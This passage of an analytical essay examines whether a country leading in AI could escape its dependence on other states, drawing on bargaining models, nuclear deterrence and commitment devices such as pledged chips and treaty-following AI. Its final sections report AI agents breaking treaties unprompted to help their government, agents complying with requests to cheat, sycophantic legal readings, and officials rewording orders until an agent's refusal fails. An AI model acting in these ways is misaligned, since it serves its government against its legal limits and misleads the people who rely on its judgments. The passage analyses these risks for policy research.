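The leader's progress is dangerous mainly if its rivals cannot respond in time. At times from the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. But it never tracked them well enough to make a first strike safe, and the Soviet Union eventually adapted. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that weapons have so far improved slowly enough for rivals to protect their second strike, and that AI research could change that by putting one country decades ahead.

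Some of the necessary steps, such as building a missile shield or filling an ocean with sensors, would take years and be hard to hide. But if the leader got much better at analysing the satellite images and radio signals it already collects, its rivals might not find out. The most worrying case is therefore a sudden improvement in software that makes existing sensors far more useful.

Rivals also have some freedom to build more weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 (Arms Control Association, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*). But several of the quickest ways to protect a deterrent make an accidental war more likely. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) warns that a state worried about its second strike may adopt launch on warning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk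 of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that weaker states losing ground may be tempted to let machines decide when to launch. Horowitz (2026) expects that states that trust their second strike will be less likely to use AI in such dangerous ways.

Other reviews of the evidence are mostly sceptical that AI would make retaliation harmless. Patell and Guest cite a RAND paper by Mitre and colleagues (2025), along with Winter-Levy and Lalwani, for the view that a decisive advantage would require meeting many demanding technical conditions at once. They also report that a then unpublished study by Coates finds such an advantage unlikely. This scepticism seems right for Russia and China over the next several years. It is less convincing for countries with small arsenals, and would be less convincing for every country if AI could soon do physical engineering as quickly as it now does mathematics. Even then,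 leaders would have to build a great deal of hardware and trust it without a full test.

### Sabotage and conventional attack

Other countries could also harm the leader in AI without using nuclear weapons. They could cut cables, shoot down satellites, break into its computers or bomb its data centres. Aschenbrenner expects superhuman hacking and huge numbers of drones to overwhelm any military without superintelligence. If he is right, other countries' conventional forces would lose most of their value within a few years.

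Sabotage may last longer as a threat, because the saboteur doesn't have to destroy everything to do serious harm. A country that runs its economy and its army on AI has more to lose when a data centre is knocked out. Data centres are also large and stay in one place, which makes them easier to attack until the leader buries them or spreads them out. But the leader could use its AI to find and fix weaknesses in its own software, and Winter-Levy considers it an open question whether AI will help hackers more than defenders.

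Pimpale argues that sabotaging the leader's AI projects would work only before the leader had trained very capable systems. A later attack could still do damage, and so might punish a broken promise, but it would no longer remove the lead. The punishment would also be risky, since he thinks direct attacks on data centres or researchers would probably start a war.

### Outgrowing everybody else

A country might escape its dependence on others without threatening anyone. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) considers whether the leader in AI could grow until the rest of the world economy hardly mattered. Today, larger economies don't systematically grow faster than smaller ones. But if machines can do nearly all work, a country can use its output to build more machines, which produce more output. Growth may then speed up as the economy gets bigger.

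Davidson uses a simple equation for this, in which *Y*₀ is an economy's starting size, *t* is time and *κ* sets the pace (he writes it as *k*, which already means harm here):

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *κY*₀*t*)

Suppose one country starts with 60% of world output and the rest of the world with 40%, and they don't trade or copy each other. When the leader's economy has grown tenfold, the others' economy has grown only two and a half times, and the leader's share is 86%. When the leader's economy has grown a hundredfold, the leader's share is 98%.

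Trade changes the result. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off, the countries that produce the other three-quarters could form a bloc, trade with each other and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest in this way. He thinks the United States might reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to around 70%.

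The largest obstacle, in his view, is that other countries could copy the leader's inventions. The leader would have to stop its own companies from making sales that enriched the country but also helped others catch up. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* objects that leaks would become much rarer once AI systems did the research, because no human researchers would know the secrets. That may be true of the research itself, but it is less persuasive for machines the leader sells abroad, since buyers can take them apart.

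A country can produce a huge share of world output and still depend on others. In the repeated game, the hegemon's size made no difference to what it would promise. A country with 98% of world output could remain bound by the countries producing the other 2% if they supplied something it couldn't replace. So the more important part of Davidson's argument here is what the leader would need to buy.

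### What the leader would still need to buy

Davidson expects the leader in AI to depend more on trade at first. It would have plenty of expert advice, but most of the world's factories, machines and workers would be in other countries. For example, American AI systems might show German workers how to use German machines to build robots, and the robots would then be in Germany. In this period *b* could rise faster than *v*, giving Germany more leverage than it has now. Its leverage would fall later if the leader built enough robots and factories at home.

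Makers of advanced chips and the tools to produce them have the clearest leverage of this kind, because no country could make such chips alone today without a large temporary loss of output.

How quickly the leader could replace a supplier matters as much as whether it could do so at all. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output to a third of its former level. If the economy then doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. In the earlier worked case, losing the others' cooperation reduced the hegemon's income by 6 in every later period, so it would keep making a transfer of up to 5.4. If it could replace them after two periods, it would keep making a transfer of only about 1.0. A supplier therefore loses most of its leverage once the leader could replace it quickly, well before the leader has actually done so.

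Raw materials might follow the same course. Before the First World War, explosives manufacturers depended on natural saltpetre. Germany then developed the Haber–Bosch process and became much less dependent on imports. Pruet and colleagues mention this example and report that researchers are now using AI to look for alternatives to rare earth elements. Finding a substitute in a laboratory may soon be quick, but building the plants to produce it would probably take years. A country with an important strait, a good site for a ground station or a large deposit of a common metal would keep its leverage longer. The leader can't invent a substitute for a strait, although it could go round one or seize it.

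Expanding into space would free a country most completely from dependence on other countries' territory. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled even a small part of the rest would need little foreign land or fuel. Davidson thinks a country already far ahead could use that energy to make a temporary lead permanent. He leaves open whether it could take much more than its share of world output if others tried to claim their part.

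Foreign researchers would probably lose their leverage sooner than foreign mines, because research is the work that AI companies are trying hardest to automate. A leader with good AI also needs less foreign text or software to train on, but it can't work out from its own records what is happening inside another country, especially when it comes to military secrets. For instance, a missile shield needs examples of decoys to tell them from warheads, and a rival can hide its decoys or stage misleading tests.

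### Recognition and joint action

The leading country may also want other countries to accept its rule, join its institutions and trust its promises. AI could make obedience easier to enforce, but it can't make people accept that rule willingly. Winter-Levy points out that the United States failed to impose the governments it wanted in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite having far better technology than its opponents. A country that wants to govern others would need some of their cooperation until it could replace their officials and police with machines, while one that only wants to be left alone could do without that cooperation much sooner.

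States can make all of these threats stronger by acting together, as the medieval merchants did. But even a united alliance against the leader loses its economic power once the leader produces more than half of world output. The leader's own allies are in a better position. The United States alone produces much less than half of world output, but with its allies it already produces more than half. It would need those allies if it wanted to outgrow its rivals soon, and they would have reason to ask what would happen to them afterwards.

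Davidson illustrates the worry with a hundred people who have equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other forty-nine. Twenty-six of those fifty-one could then do the same to the other twenty-five, and so on. Members who expect this might refuse to join, which gives them some leverage over how the leader treats everyone. Davidson thinks they might join anyway if a shared ideology united them, or if they could use AI to make a binding promise not to split again. A single country with more than half of world output wouldn't need partners.

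### How far ahead is the United States?

The American lead is easier to see in resources than in models. Pruet and colleagues roughly estimated in February 2026 that the United States had more than five million chips dedicated to AI. Private AI investment in the United States exceeded $100 billion in 2024, and the largest American computing companies spent several times as much on AI infrastructure in 2025. If the most important advances need far more resources than anyone has invested so far, Pruet and colleagues think only the United States and perhaps China could achieve them.

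The models are closer together in ability. Only a few countries produce the most advanced ones, but Pruet and colleagues observe that many groups are not far behind. Groups with enormous computing resources have been the first to reach each new level of ability, but better algorithms have also brought very fast progress, and rivals can copy them. Davidson gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose developers copied American training techniques and improved on them.

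Aschenbrenner himself expected China to be a serious competitor. In Situational Awareness, he noted that over the previous decade China had built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He also thought China could steal the most important American algorithms unless AI companies greatly improved their security.

The gap in ability could grow even if the gap in months stayed the same. If AI doubled the speed of AI research, for example, a six-month lag would represent as much progress as a one-year lag did before.

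Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a couple of years would bring complete dominance, though he says months could be enough if AI improved explosively. As long as rivals are not far behind, the United States is well short of a lead of years. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) agree that a decisive military advantage would require a sudden leap, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and add that it would also have to defeat nuclear deterrents. After such a leap in AI, the leader would still have to turn it into a working way to find submarines.

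### Three outcomes

A lead in AI could leave the others with some leverage, take it away for a limited time, or take it away for good. In the repeated game, each outcome would affect a promise differently. The table again uses *δ* = 0.9 and *b* = 10.

| Outcome | What breaking the promise would lose the leader | Largest transfer it would keep making |
|---|---|---|
| Superiority with some leverage left (*v* = 9, *k* = 2) | 3 in every later period | 2.7 |
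| Superiority for 5 periods | Nothing for 5 periods, then 6 in every period | 3.2 |
| Superiority for 20 periods | Nothing for 20 periods, then 6 in every period | 0.7 |
| Complete independence | Nothing, ever | 0 |

A short period of dominance does little to weaken the leader's promise, because the leader still has to deal with the others afterwards. It keeps its word through five periods in which nobody can punish it, provided it expects the others to remember a breach and regain their leverage.

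But the leader could use those five periods to prevent the others from ever recovering, by disarming them, stopping them from building their own AI, or claiming resources in space. The belief that AI will bring a decisive advantage therefore usually includes a separate claim about how long the advantage will last. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes it as the view that the lead "can be maintained indefinitely or even increased". If the leader can make a temporary advantage permanent, and wants to, the others should expect the outcome in the bottom row of the table rather than the second.

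Complete independence would require much more than the best AI. The leader would need a domestic substitute for everything it imports, protection from missiles and sabotage, and no wish for anyone's recognition. Even then, people inside the country could hold it back. None of the evidence from 2026 shows a country close to that level of independence.

A decisive lead in AI could, however, remove the leverage behind one promise long before it removes the leverage behind another. Robots and new materials might make the leader self-sufficient while Russia's and China's nuclear-armed submarines were still safe in the ocean. The leader would then have a strong reason not to attack either country but no comparable reason to share its wealth with them. Countries without nuclear weapons would have lost the leverage to hold the leader to either promise.

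## Can the bargain be fixed before the lead becomes decisive?

Other countries have more to bargain with now than they may have in ten years, which is a good reason to settle the terms early. But they can also see that the AI leader may get much stronger, so they will judge any terms by what the leader could do to them later.

### When a rising state cannot buy peace

Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), worked out when a state whose power is declining will fight rather than accept a deal. In his model, two states divide something valuable, such as territory, in every period, and either can go to war instead. The winner keeps everything for good, but war destroys part of the value. Once the rising state is stronger, it won't accept less than it could win by fighting, which limits what it can credibly promise now. The declining state fights if it could get more by fighting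 at once than the rising state can credibly promise.

Bargaining fails, Powell shows, when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus from peace. The surplus is what remains of the total after each side takes what it could secure by fighting. For a single rise in power, and states that care almost as much about the future as about the present, the condition for war becomes:

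Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning, and *d* is the share of the value that war destroys. In the table, *d* = 0.2 and the rising state starts with an even chance of winning, so the declining state can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 per period if it fights now.

| Rising state's later chance of winning | Share it could then win by fighting | Most it would leave the other state | Does the other state fight now? |
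|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.52 | No |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Indifferent |
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.28 | Yes |

A rise to 0.9 breaks the bargain, because 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 is more than 0.2, but a rise to 0.6 does not, because 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 is less than 0.2.

The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. With a discount factor of 0.9, the declining state gets 4 in present value by fighting now. If the rise to 0.9 comes in one jump, waiting is worth at most 3.5, even if the declining state gets everything in the first period. If the same rise takes two equal steps, waiting can be worth about 4.2, and with four steps about 5.3, because the rising state will accept bad terms for longer while it grows. AI research that packs decades of military progress into a year or two would remove this extra time.

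Powell's condition determines only when the weaker side fights, not whether the stronger side keeps its promises if there is no fight. After the rise to 0.6, the rising state takes whatever its new strength allows, and nothing in the model makes it honour an older promise to take less.

The threat of nuclear war can keep the peace even if the leader breaks its promise. If war would destroy at least half of everything, no rise in power can satisfy the condition, because the probability of winning can't rise by more than 1. A rival that fears nuclear war might therefore do nothing while the leader's advantage grows, and then lose nearly everything without a fight.

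### How an expected lead weakens today's promises

*Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* notes that theorists of cooperation have usually held that a longer "shadow of the future", meaning that states give more weight to their future dealings with each other, helps them keep agreements. On this view, a leader that expects to outgrow every other state has less reason to keep its agreements, because those future dealings matter less to it.

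In the repeated game, the hegemon keeps its word because the others would punish a breach in later periods. Now suppose that each period carries a chance *h* that its lead becomes decisive before the next one. After that it can take what it likes, whether or not it kept its earlier promises, so those later periods drop out of the comparison. The others can punish it next period only with probability 1 − *h*. The discount factor *δ* therefore becomes *δ*(1 − *h*), and the condition for keeping its word becomes:

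*s* ≤ *δ*(1 − *h*)(*b* − *v* + *k*)

With *δ* = 0.9 and leverage of 6, as in the first row of the original worked case, the limit falls like this:

| Chance per period that the lead becomes decisive (*h*) | Average wait, in periods | Largest transfer the hegemon would keep making |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never happens | 5.4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 0.3 | About 3 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | About 1 | 0.5 |

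The others can withhold the same amount in the last row as in the first. Only the leader's expectations have changed, and they don't have to be right. Officials in Washington who wrongly believed that AI was about to end their dependence on their allies would have the same reason to break promises as officials who were right.

A known date for the lead becoming decisive would do more damage than a chance of it each period, because the agreement would unravel as Bull's employment contract did. With *h* at 0.3, the lead takes about three periods on average to become decisive, but the hegemon still keeps a promise of 3.8 because it may always need the others again in the next period.

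The chance *h* will probably rise as AI improves. If it does, an agreement that asks for the same payment every year would eventually fail, and states that foresee this will trust it less from the start. They would do better to ask for most of what they want while *h* is low.

### Can a state prove that it will show restraint?

A leader might try to reassure its rivals by accepting a burden that an aggressive state would refuse. Patell and Guest sort such signals into four kinds, following Quek.

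| Signal | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a nuclear base abroad |
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public promise that voters would punish it for breaking |
| Reducible cost | At once, but it recovers some or all of the payment if it keeps its word | Assets left with a third party |

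They then model a leader that may be either restrained or aggressive, and a rival that doesn't know which. The rival can attack before the leader gains a decisive advantage, or wait and hope the leader won't use that advantage to dominate it. Suppose an early war would set each side back by 10, and dominating the rival would be worth 50 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one.

A restrained leader would accept a sunk cost of up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would accept up to 60, because avoiding the war saves it 10 and also lets it gain 50 later. The aggressive leader will therefore accept any sunk cost that the restrained leader would, so the rival learns nothing from it. Installment costs fail for the same reason. But in an ordinary crisis, a state wants to show that it cares a lot about the outcome, and accepting such costs does show this.

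A penalty for domination can hold back even an aggressive leader, so the rival doesn't need to know whether the leader is aggressive. But the penalty has to be at least as large as the gain from domination. If the gain is 50 and the penalty is only 49, an aggressive leader would promise restraint, wait for its advantage, and then break the promise.

Patell and Guest find a case in which a penalty would expose an aggressive leader. The penalty would have to be at least 60, and the leader would have to fear leaving its advantage unused more than it fears an early war. It would then refuse the penalty, revealing that it is aggressive, and the rival would attack.

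AI-driven growth may make today's penalties trivial, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A restrained leader may also turn aggressive, which they call the type shift problem. A rival that would lose 50 under domination and 10 in a war will wait only if it puts the chance of such a change at 20% or less.

That 20% applies if the leader is certain to gain a decisive advantage. Suppose instead that the rival sees a 50% chance that AI can bring such an advantage and, if it can, an 80% chance that this leader would get it. The leader then has a 40% chance of being able to dominate. The rival will wait as long as it thinks the leader is no more than 50% likely to use the advantage, which means that much weaker evidence of restraint is enough.

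This is why Patell and Guest think modest measures could be worth taking together even though none would be enough alone. For example, a government could appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, and keep talking to its rivals so that they get fresh evidence as officials change. Some measures could backfire. Rivals might take a public rule about weapons derived from AI as a sign that such weapons are on the way.

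Their case is fairly convincing for the next few years, but the uncertainty it relies on won't last if AI keeps improving and a decisive lead starts to look likely. Their case also covers only whether a rival will refrain from attacking. A country promised a share of the wealth doesn't benefit from being unsure whether it will receive it.

### Moving power instead of promising benefits

In *Bargaining over power* (2011), Thomas Chadefaux asks why a rising state doesn't give up some of its future strength. In his model, two states bargain over territory and over the military resources that determine who would win a war in the next period. He proves that when they can bargain over both, they never fight, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise be.

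In the earlier example, a rising state heading for a 0.9 chance of winning could agree to stop at 0.75. The other state would then be willing to wait. The rising state would gain by limiting itself, because it could count on 0.60 per period instead of the 0.40 it would get from a war now. The other state wouldn't have to trust the rising state's intentions, because the rising state would be weaker than it would have been without the limit.

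States have made deals of this kind. After the First World War the United States was building a fleet that would have overtaken Britain's. The five main naval powers then limited their fleets under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Chadefaux reports involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In 1951 France, West Germany and four neighbours put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. The authority could fine members but had no force to make them pay. Chadefaux thinks it still helped, because it would have given early warning if Germany had begun to rearm.

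These cases show that rising states will sometimes accept limits, but not that those limits prevented war. Some limits are also easy to undo. On 30 July 1914 the French prime minister pulled troops back 10 kilometres from the German border, and General Joffre soon reversed the order. Other limits harm third countries. When Russia's victories over Turkey alarmed Austria after 1769, the powers restored the balance by taking land from Poland. Small countries might have similar reasons to worry about an AI deal between Washington and Beijing.

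Katzke and Futerman would prefer to prevent the shift altogether. In their model of a race to superintelligence, each state prefers mutual restraint and will race only if it expects the other to race, so reliable inspection could keep both from starting. They think inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. This seems doubtful, because some companies that sell AI to the public also say they aim to build AI that outperforms people at most or all intellectual work.

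### Does one concession lead to another?

A state that gives up power is weaker the next time it bargains, so it may have to give up more. James Fearon modelled this in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) with two states whose territory determines their chances of winning a future war. He proved that if small transfers of territory change those chances only slightly, the states never fight, and one takes territory from the other a little at a time, never enough to make it fight.

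This kind of peace can end with one state losing all its territory. Suppose the first state makes the demands, each state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory, the discount factor is 0.9, and a war would cost the second state a tenth of the value of holding all the territory forever. The first state then takes another 1% of the territory in each period. If the two start from an even split, the first state has everything after about 50 periods.

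The outcome changes if defence is strong enough to give a small state a better chance of holding out than its size suggests. If the odds are half as sensitive to territory as before, the bargaining settles at 70% for the first state and 30% for the second. Even a first state that began with 90% would hand some territory back, because the second would have a 30% chance of winning a war while holding only 10% of the land. If the odds are twice as sensitive, one state ends up with everything or nearly everything.

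A leader in AI that wanted a stable settlement could therefore begin by sharing defences, such as software that protects other countries' power grids and military networks. This would give those countries a better chance of holding out without making them much more dangerous to the leader, and it would make any later concession less risky for both sides.

Sudden jumps in power remain a problem. Chadefaux's example is a state's first nuclear weapon, and a system that could reliably find submarines might be another. In some versions of the model, any jump can lead to war between very patient states. Powell shows that in others, where war destroys a fifth of the value, the chance of winning has to jump by at least 0.25 before war can result.

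### Can a passing threat win lasting rights?

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson modelled a similar bargain inside countries in 2001. The poor can threaten revolution only occasionally, when they are well organised. According to Fearon's summary of the model in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, the rich cannot commit to sharing wealth later, because by then the poor will no longer be able to threaten them.

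Suppose a revolution would bring the poor 3 a year, the rich can hand over at most 10 in any year, and the poor can threaten them in one year out of five. The rich pay only in the years when they are threatened. With a discount factor of 0.9, these payments are worth 28 to a poor population that is threatening revolt now, because it receives 10 at once and an average of 2 a year afterwards. Revolution is worth 30, so the poor revolt. If the vote would let them secure 4 every year, it is worth 40, and they accept it instead.

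In an earlier paper, Acemoglu and Robinson used this reasoning to explain why Western elites extended the vote in the nineteenth century. By the same reasoning, countries losing leverage over a leader in AI should ask for a say in its decisions while they still have something to threaten it with. They have even more reason to do so than the poor in the example, whose strength returns every few years.

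But a right can remain in law after the power that backed it is gone. Acemoglu and Robinson (2008), in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, distinguish formal political power from the power people have in practice, for example through money or force. When a reform gives others more formal power, the old elite has a stronger reason to invest in practical power, and may offset some or all of the change. The American South after the Civil War fits this pattern. Black men gained the vote, and white elites then used violence, poll taxes and literacy tests to take away most of the power it gave them.

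A leader that gave other countries votes over its AI would also be tempted to build a second system outside the shared project, much as the American armed forces kept their own satellites outside Intelsat. The votes would be worth more if the other members held something the project needed, such as part of its hardware, and could check that no rival project existed.

### What an early transfer would involve

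Chips are probably the easiest kind of AI power to divide, because people can count them and they stay where someone puts them. The leader could let other countries own and control a fixed share of the world's supply, or limit its own supply. Know-how is harder to give up, since researchers can't forget what they have learned. But Chadefaux argues that knowledge mostly matters in combination with material things, so a state can offset an advantage in one by giving up some of the other. If power depended equally on both, a leader whose know-how had doubled could cancel the gain by halving its hardware. If its know-how had improved a hundredfold, it would have to give up 99% of its hardware, which no government is likely to do.

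Handing over the weights of a frontier model is quicker than teaching other countries to train their own, and the leader can't take the weights back. But the weights soon become less valuable as newer models come out, and they are of little use to a country without enough chips to run them. Knowing how to train models would stay useful for longer.

The leader could also remain partly dependent on its allies by continuing to buy advanced chips and chipmaking machines from them. It wouldn't have to hand over anything new, and its outside option *v* would stay low. If it started building its own chip factory, the allies could see the construction years before the factory opened. The United States has been moving the other way, with large subsidies for making chips at home.

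A one-time transfer also won't hold if the leader keeps growing faster than everyone else. Chadefaux makes the same point about destroying ships while the economy that built them keeps expanding. The parties would need to adjust the shares regularly, and each adjustment would again depend on the leader's cooperation.

### Why the leader might refuse

The leader in Chadefaux's model gives up power to avoid a war, so it has to believe war is a real possibility. In the earlier example, the leader gets 0.60 if it stops at 0.75, 0.72 if it goes on to 0.9 in peace, and 0.40 if the other side attacks first. It therefore gains from limiting itself only if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 37.5%. An American president may well doubt that anyone would attack a nuclear power over its data centres.

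A leader that gives up power to satisfy one rival weakens itself against the others. If the United States limited its AI to reassure China, it would have less of an advantage over Russia too. Chadefaux shows that with three states this problem can make war the better choice, although his model leaves out alliances. Transferred know-how or weights could also spread to terrorists or to governments that would misuse them, so even a leader with no wish to dominate anybody has a reason to refuse.

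Impatient leaders are another obstacle, because a limit on power takes effect now but brings much of its benefit later. Chadefaux suggests that democracies may be less patient than autocracies, and that a rising democracy facing a declining autocracy may be the most dangerous pair. He admits that nobody can observe patience directly, so this is a guess. Concessions can also be dangerous for the politicians who make them. Many on the Japanese right felt betrayed when the prime minister, Hamaguchi, signed a follow-up to the Washington treaty, and in 1930 an assassin shot him. Patell and Guest expect some Americans to regard any reassurance as a gift to adversaries, but argue that its purpose is to spare America a war.

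Even governments that want a deal may take too long to reach one. *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* argues that when states expect an agreement to last, they have more reason to hold out for good terms. A permanent division of power over AI would give them that reason, and the side whose position is improving loses less by waiting.

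## Could machines or pledged assets take the place of an enforcer?

A leader in AI that refuses to give up any of its power might still accept a device that would punish it for breaking its commitments or prevent it from doing so. The device would have to keep working after other states had lost the means to punish the leader themselves. Patell and Guest describe several such devices and call them speculative. They think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such deep limits on its sovereignty today, but a serious risk of attack by rivals could change that.

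### Chips kept in another country

The leader could put assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its promise. But if the assets are due back on a known date, the leader can wait until then to attack. Patell and Guest therefore suggest pledging AI chips, which never have to be returned. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely to train and run its models. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy them.

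Such a pledge would give other states leverage they otherwise lack. Suppose a hegemon no longer needs anyone's cooperation and fears no one, so it would keep no promise that required a sacrifice. It then pledges chips that bring it 6 per period. If it could never replace the chips, it would again keep making a transfer of up to 5.4 in the earlier repeated game. If it could replace them after ten periods, the limit would be about 3.5. A country with its own chip factories might replace them fairly soon.

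The pledge also has to grow with the leader's economy. Suppose a country earns all its income from its chips, keeps 30% of them abroad, and has promised to share a fifth of its income. It would lose more by cheating than it would gain. If it then doubles the number of chips at home and sends no more abroad, the share abroad falls to about 18%, and it would gain by cheating. Patell and Guest suggest raising the pledge as the economy grows, but the leader would have to cooperate with each increase. They also suggest pledging things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as historical artefacts, but a government ready to dominate the world would probably be willing to lose them.

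The leader could also take the chips back by force. If dominating a rival is worth 50 to the leader, as in the earlier example, and the leader has an even chance of recovering the chips, the pledge has to be worth 100 rather than 50. With a 90% chance of recovery, it has to be worth 500. However, even a host that can't defend the chips can prevent their recovery by destroying them before the leader's forces arrive, so the leader would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

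Somebody in the host country must also decide whether a breach has occurred. A small country that relies on the leader for protection might ignore a real breach, and a hostile country might invent one to keep the chips. Spreading the chips across several hosts would reduce both dangers.

### Penalties that need no decision

If a penalty were automatic, nobody would have to decide to impose it, so a government's fear of a much stronger state could not prevent it. Patell and Guest's simplest example is a switch that cuts the power to important military data centres if it detects an American first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation.

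The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran contained a partly automatic penalty. If any participant told the UN Security Council that another was seriously failing to comply, sanctions would return after a set period unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Governments would still have to apply the sanctions.

False alarms are a serious danger with such devices. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on how AI systems might make binding promises, points out that unusual weather has contributed to near-launches of nuclear weapons. A device with a 1% chance of a false alarm each year would have a 26% chance of at least one in thirty years. The parties could add a way to stop the device, but the leader might use it to escape a deserved penalty. They could have the device lock the data centres for a month instead of destroying them, but the leader might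 accept a month without them in order to dominate a rival.

A rival might also fake evidence of an attack to cripple the leader. The leader would therefore want the switch to act only when an attack was nearly certain, while its rivals would want it to act on weaker evidence. The switch deters only if the leader's own decision-makers know about it and believe it works. The Soviet Union, by contrast, largely kept quiet about its Dead Hand system.

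Automatic penalties suit promises whose breach would be obvious, such as a promise not to launch missiles. According to the same essay, simple devices probably could not represent most complicated agreements. For example, a switch could hardly determine whether a country had shared the benefits of AI fairly.

The leader could get around the switch by building new data centres without one. Patell and Guest note that this would be expensive, which is some protection. They also consider having existing data centres shut down if sensors or inspectors found a new one without a switch, but that works only while the leader depends on the existing ones.

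### Weapons that fire only in defence

In 1987, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed another approach, active shields, which are weapons with built-in limits that prevent or restrict their use in an attack. For example, a system that could fire only after an enemy had attacked would be useless for a first strike. States already put locks on nuclear weapons to stop individuals from launching them without permission. Those locks show that a weapon's use can be restricted, but the state itself controls the codes.

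An active shield would have to detect whether an attack was under way. Its owner might feed it false signals to make it fire first, and an enemy might hide a real attack to keep it from firing. Patell and Guest add that each side would push for a test that it secretly knew how to fool. A simpler limit would be easier to agree on. For example, an American Minuteman III missile could disable itself on entering a particular country's airspace, which would require it to detect only its location, not who had started the war.

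But that limit would also stop the United States from using the missile to retaliate against that country. Even an interceptor that fires only at incoming missiles would let the leader launch a first strike with other weapons and then shoot down whatever its victim fired back. To prevent this, the shield would have to recognise retaliation and let it through, and few governments would agree to that.

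Most of the leader's weapons would also have to be of this kind, or it could attack with the rest. Its rivals would need to check that nobody had removed the limits or built replacements without them. Patell and Guest think that even an imperfect shield could help if it made a first strike likely to fail and a defence likely to succeed.

### AI that refuses to break a promise

The leader could also build the limits into its AI, as a foreclosure guarantee. But the abilities needed to overpower other countries are hard to leave out, because they may appear as a by-product of general progress. Even an AI with no military skills could help invent a material or sensor that proved decisive in war. Ruling out all such research would mean giving up much of the good that AI could do.

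Otherwise the AI would have to refuse to use these abilities. The United States has promised to respect other states' sovereignty in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. An AI company could write the same principle into its model specification, the document that sets out how it wants its models to behave, and train the models to follow it. But the company could delete the principle at any time. To make that harder, Patell and Guest suggest a public procedure for changing the specification, audits whenever somebody removes a safeguard, and tight limits on who can use a model without that safeguard.

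O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) make a broader proposal in *Law-Following AI*, which is to build AI agents that are loyal to the people they work for but refuse to break the law for them. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) recounts that they draw on the law governing people who act for others, which assumes that an employee or representative keeps an independent duty to obey the law. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments should verify that agents will obey the law, even under contrary instructions, before giving them government power. This could restore part of the protection lost when machines replace soldiers and officials who might have refused an unlawful order.

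But a country's own law may allow it to break its promises to foreigners, as American law did with the Kiowa and Comanche. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) therefore propose agents that obey their government except where this would violate a particular treaty. Suppose an official orders such an agent to disable another country's power grid. The agent would search the treaty for provisions that might forbid this, consider their plausible readings, and look up any rulings by the treaty's tribunal. It would then estimate the chance that the attack would breach the treaty, and refuse if that chance was higher than the treaty allowed.

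Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that ordinary AI agents would make treaties less reliable than they are now. A loyal agent with no respect for law has no conscience, no career to protect and no fear of foreign sanctions, and it is unlikely to leak a violation to the press. They cite experiments in which machine agents went along with requests to cheat much more often than human agents did. A loyal agent might also break a treaty without orders because it judged that this would help its government. Other states could not tell whether the government had ordered the breach, and would probably assume that it had.

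They hope that treaty-following agents could make promises to share the benefits of AI "nearly irrevocable". This is harder than securing a promise not to attack, because an agent can prevent an attack by refusing to take part, but sharing wealth requires somebody to pay. The agents would need enough control over the leader's budget or economy to hold up other business until the payment went through, and a government would be very reluctant to give them that control.

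A hegemon that interprets its own treaties can in effect release itself from them, and an AI it has trained might do the interpreting for it. Training on human approval tends to make models agree with their users, so the AI may favour strained readings that suit its government. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that AI models could describe the correct method for identifying customary international law but had not used it to reach their own answers. Lack of legal skill does not explain this, since AI-written submissions to a leading international law competition in 2025 received average to superior scores. To guard against strained readings, Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest a human tribunal that would settle disputes and also rule on hypothetical cases in advance.

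A government could still divide a breach into small tasks and give each one to a different agent. Each agent might conclude that its own part was lawful, or that another agent was responsible for anything illegal.

*Mind The Gap* (2026) objects that treaty-following AI relies on models that behave probabilistically. If an agent refuses 99% of unlawful orders, an official who rewords an order 200 times has about an 87% chance of getting it accepted at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. One reply is that a large attack needs many agents, which are unlikely to all fail at once. This helps less if the agents are copies of one model, because wording that gets past one copy will probably get past the rest.

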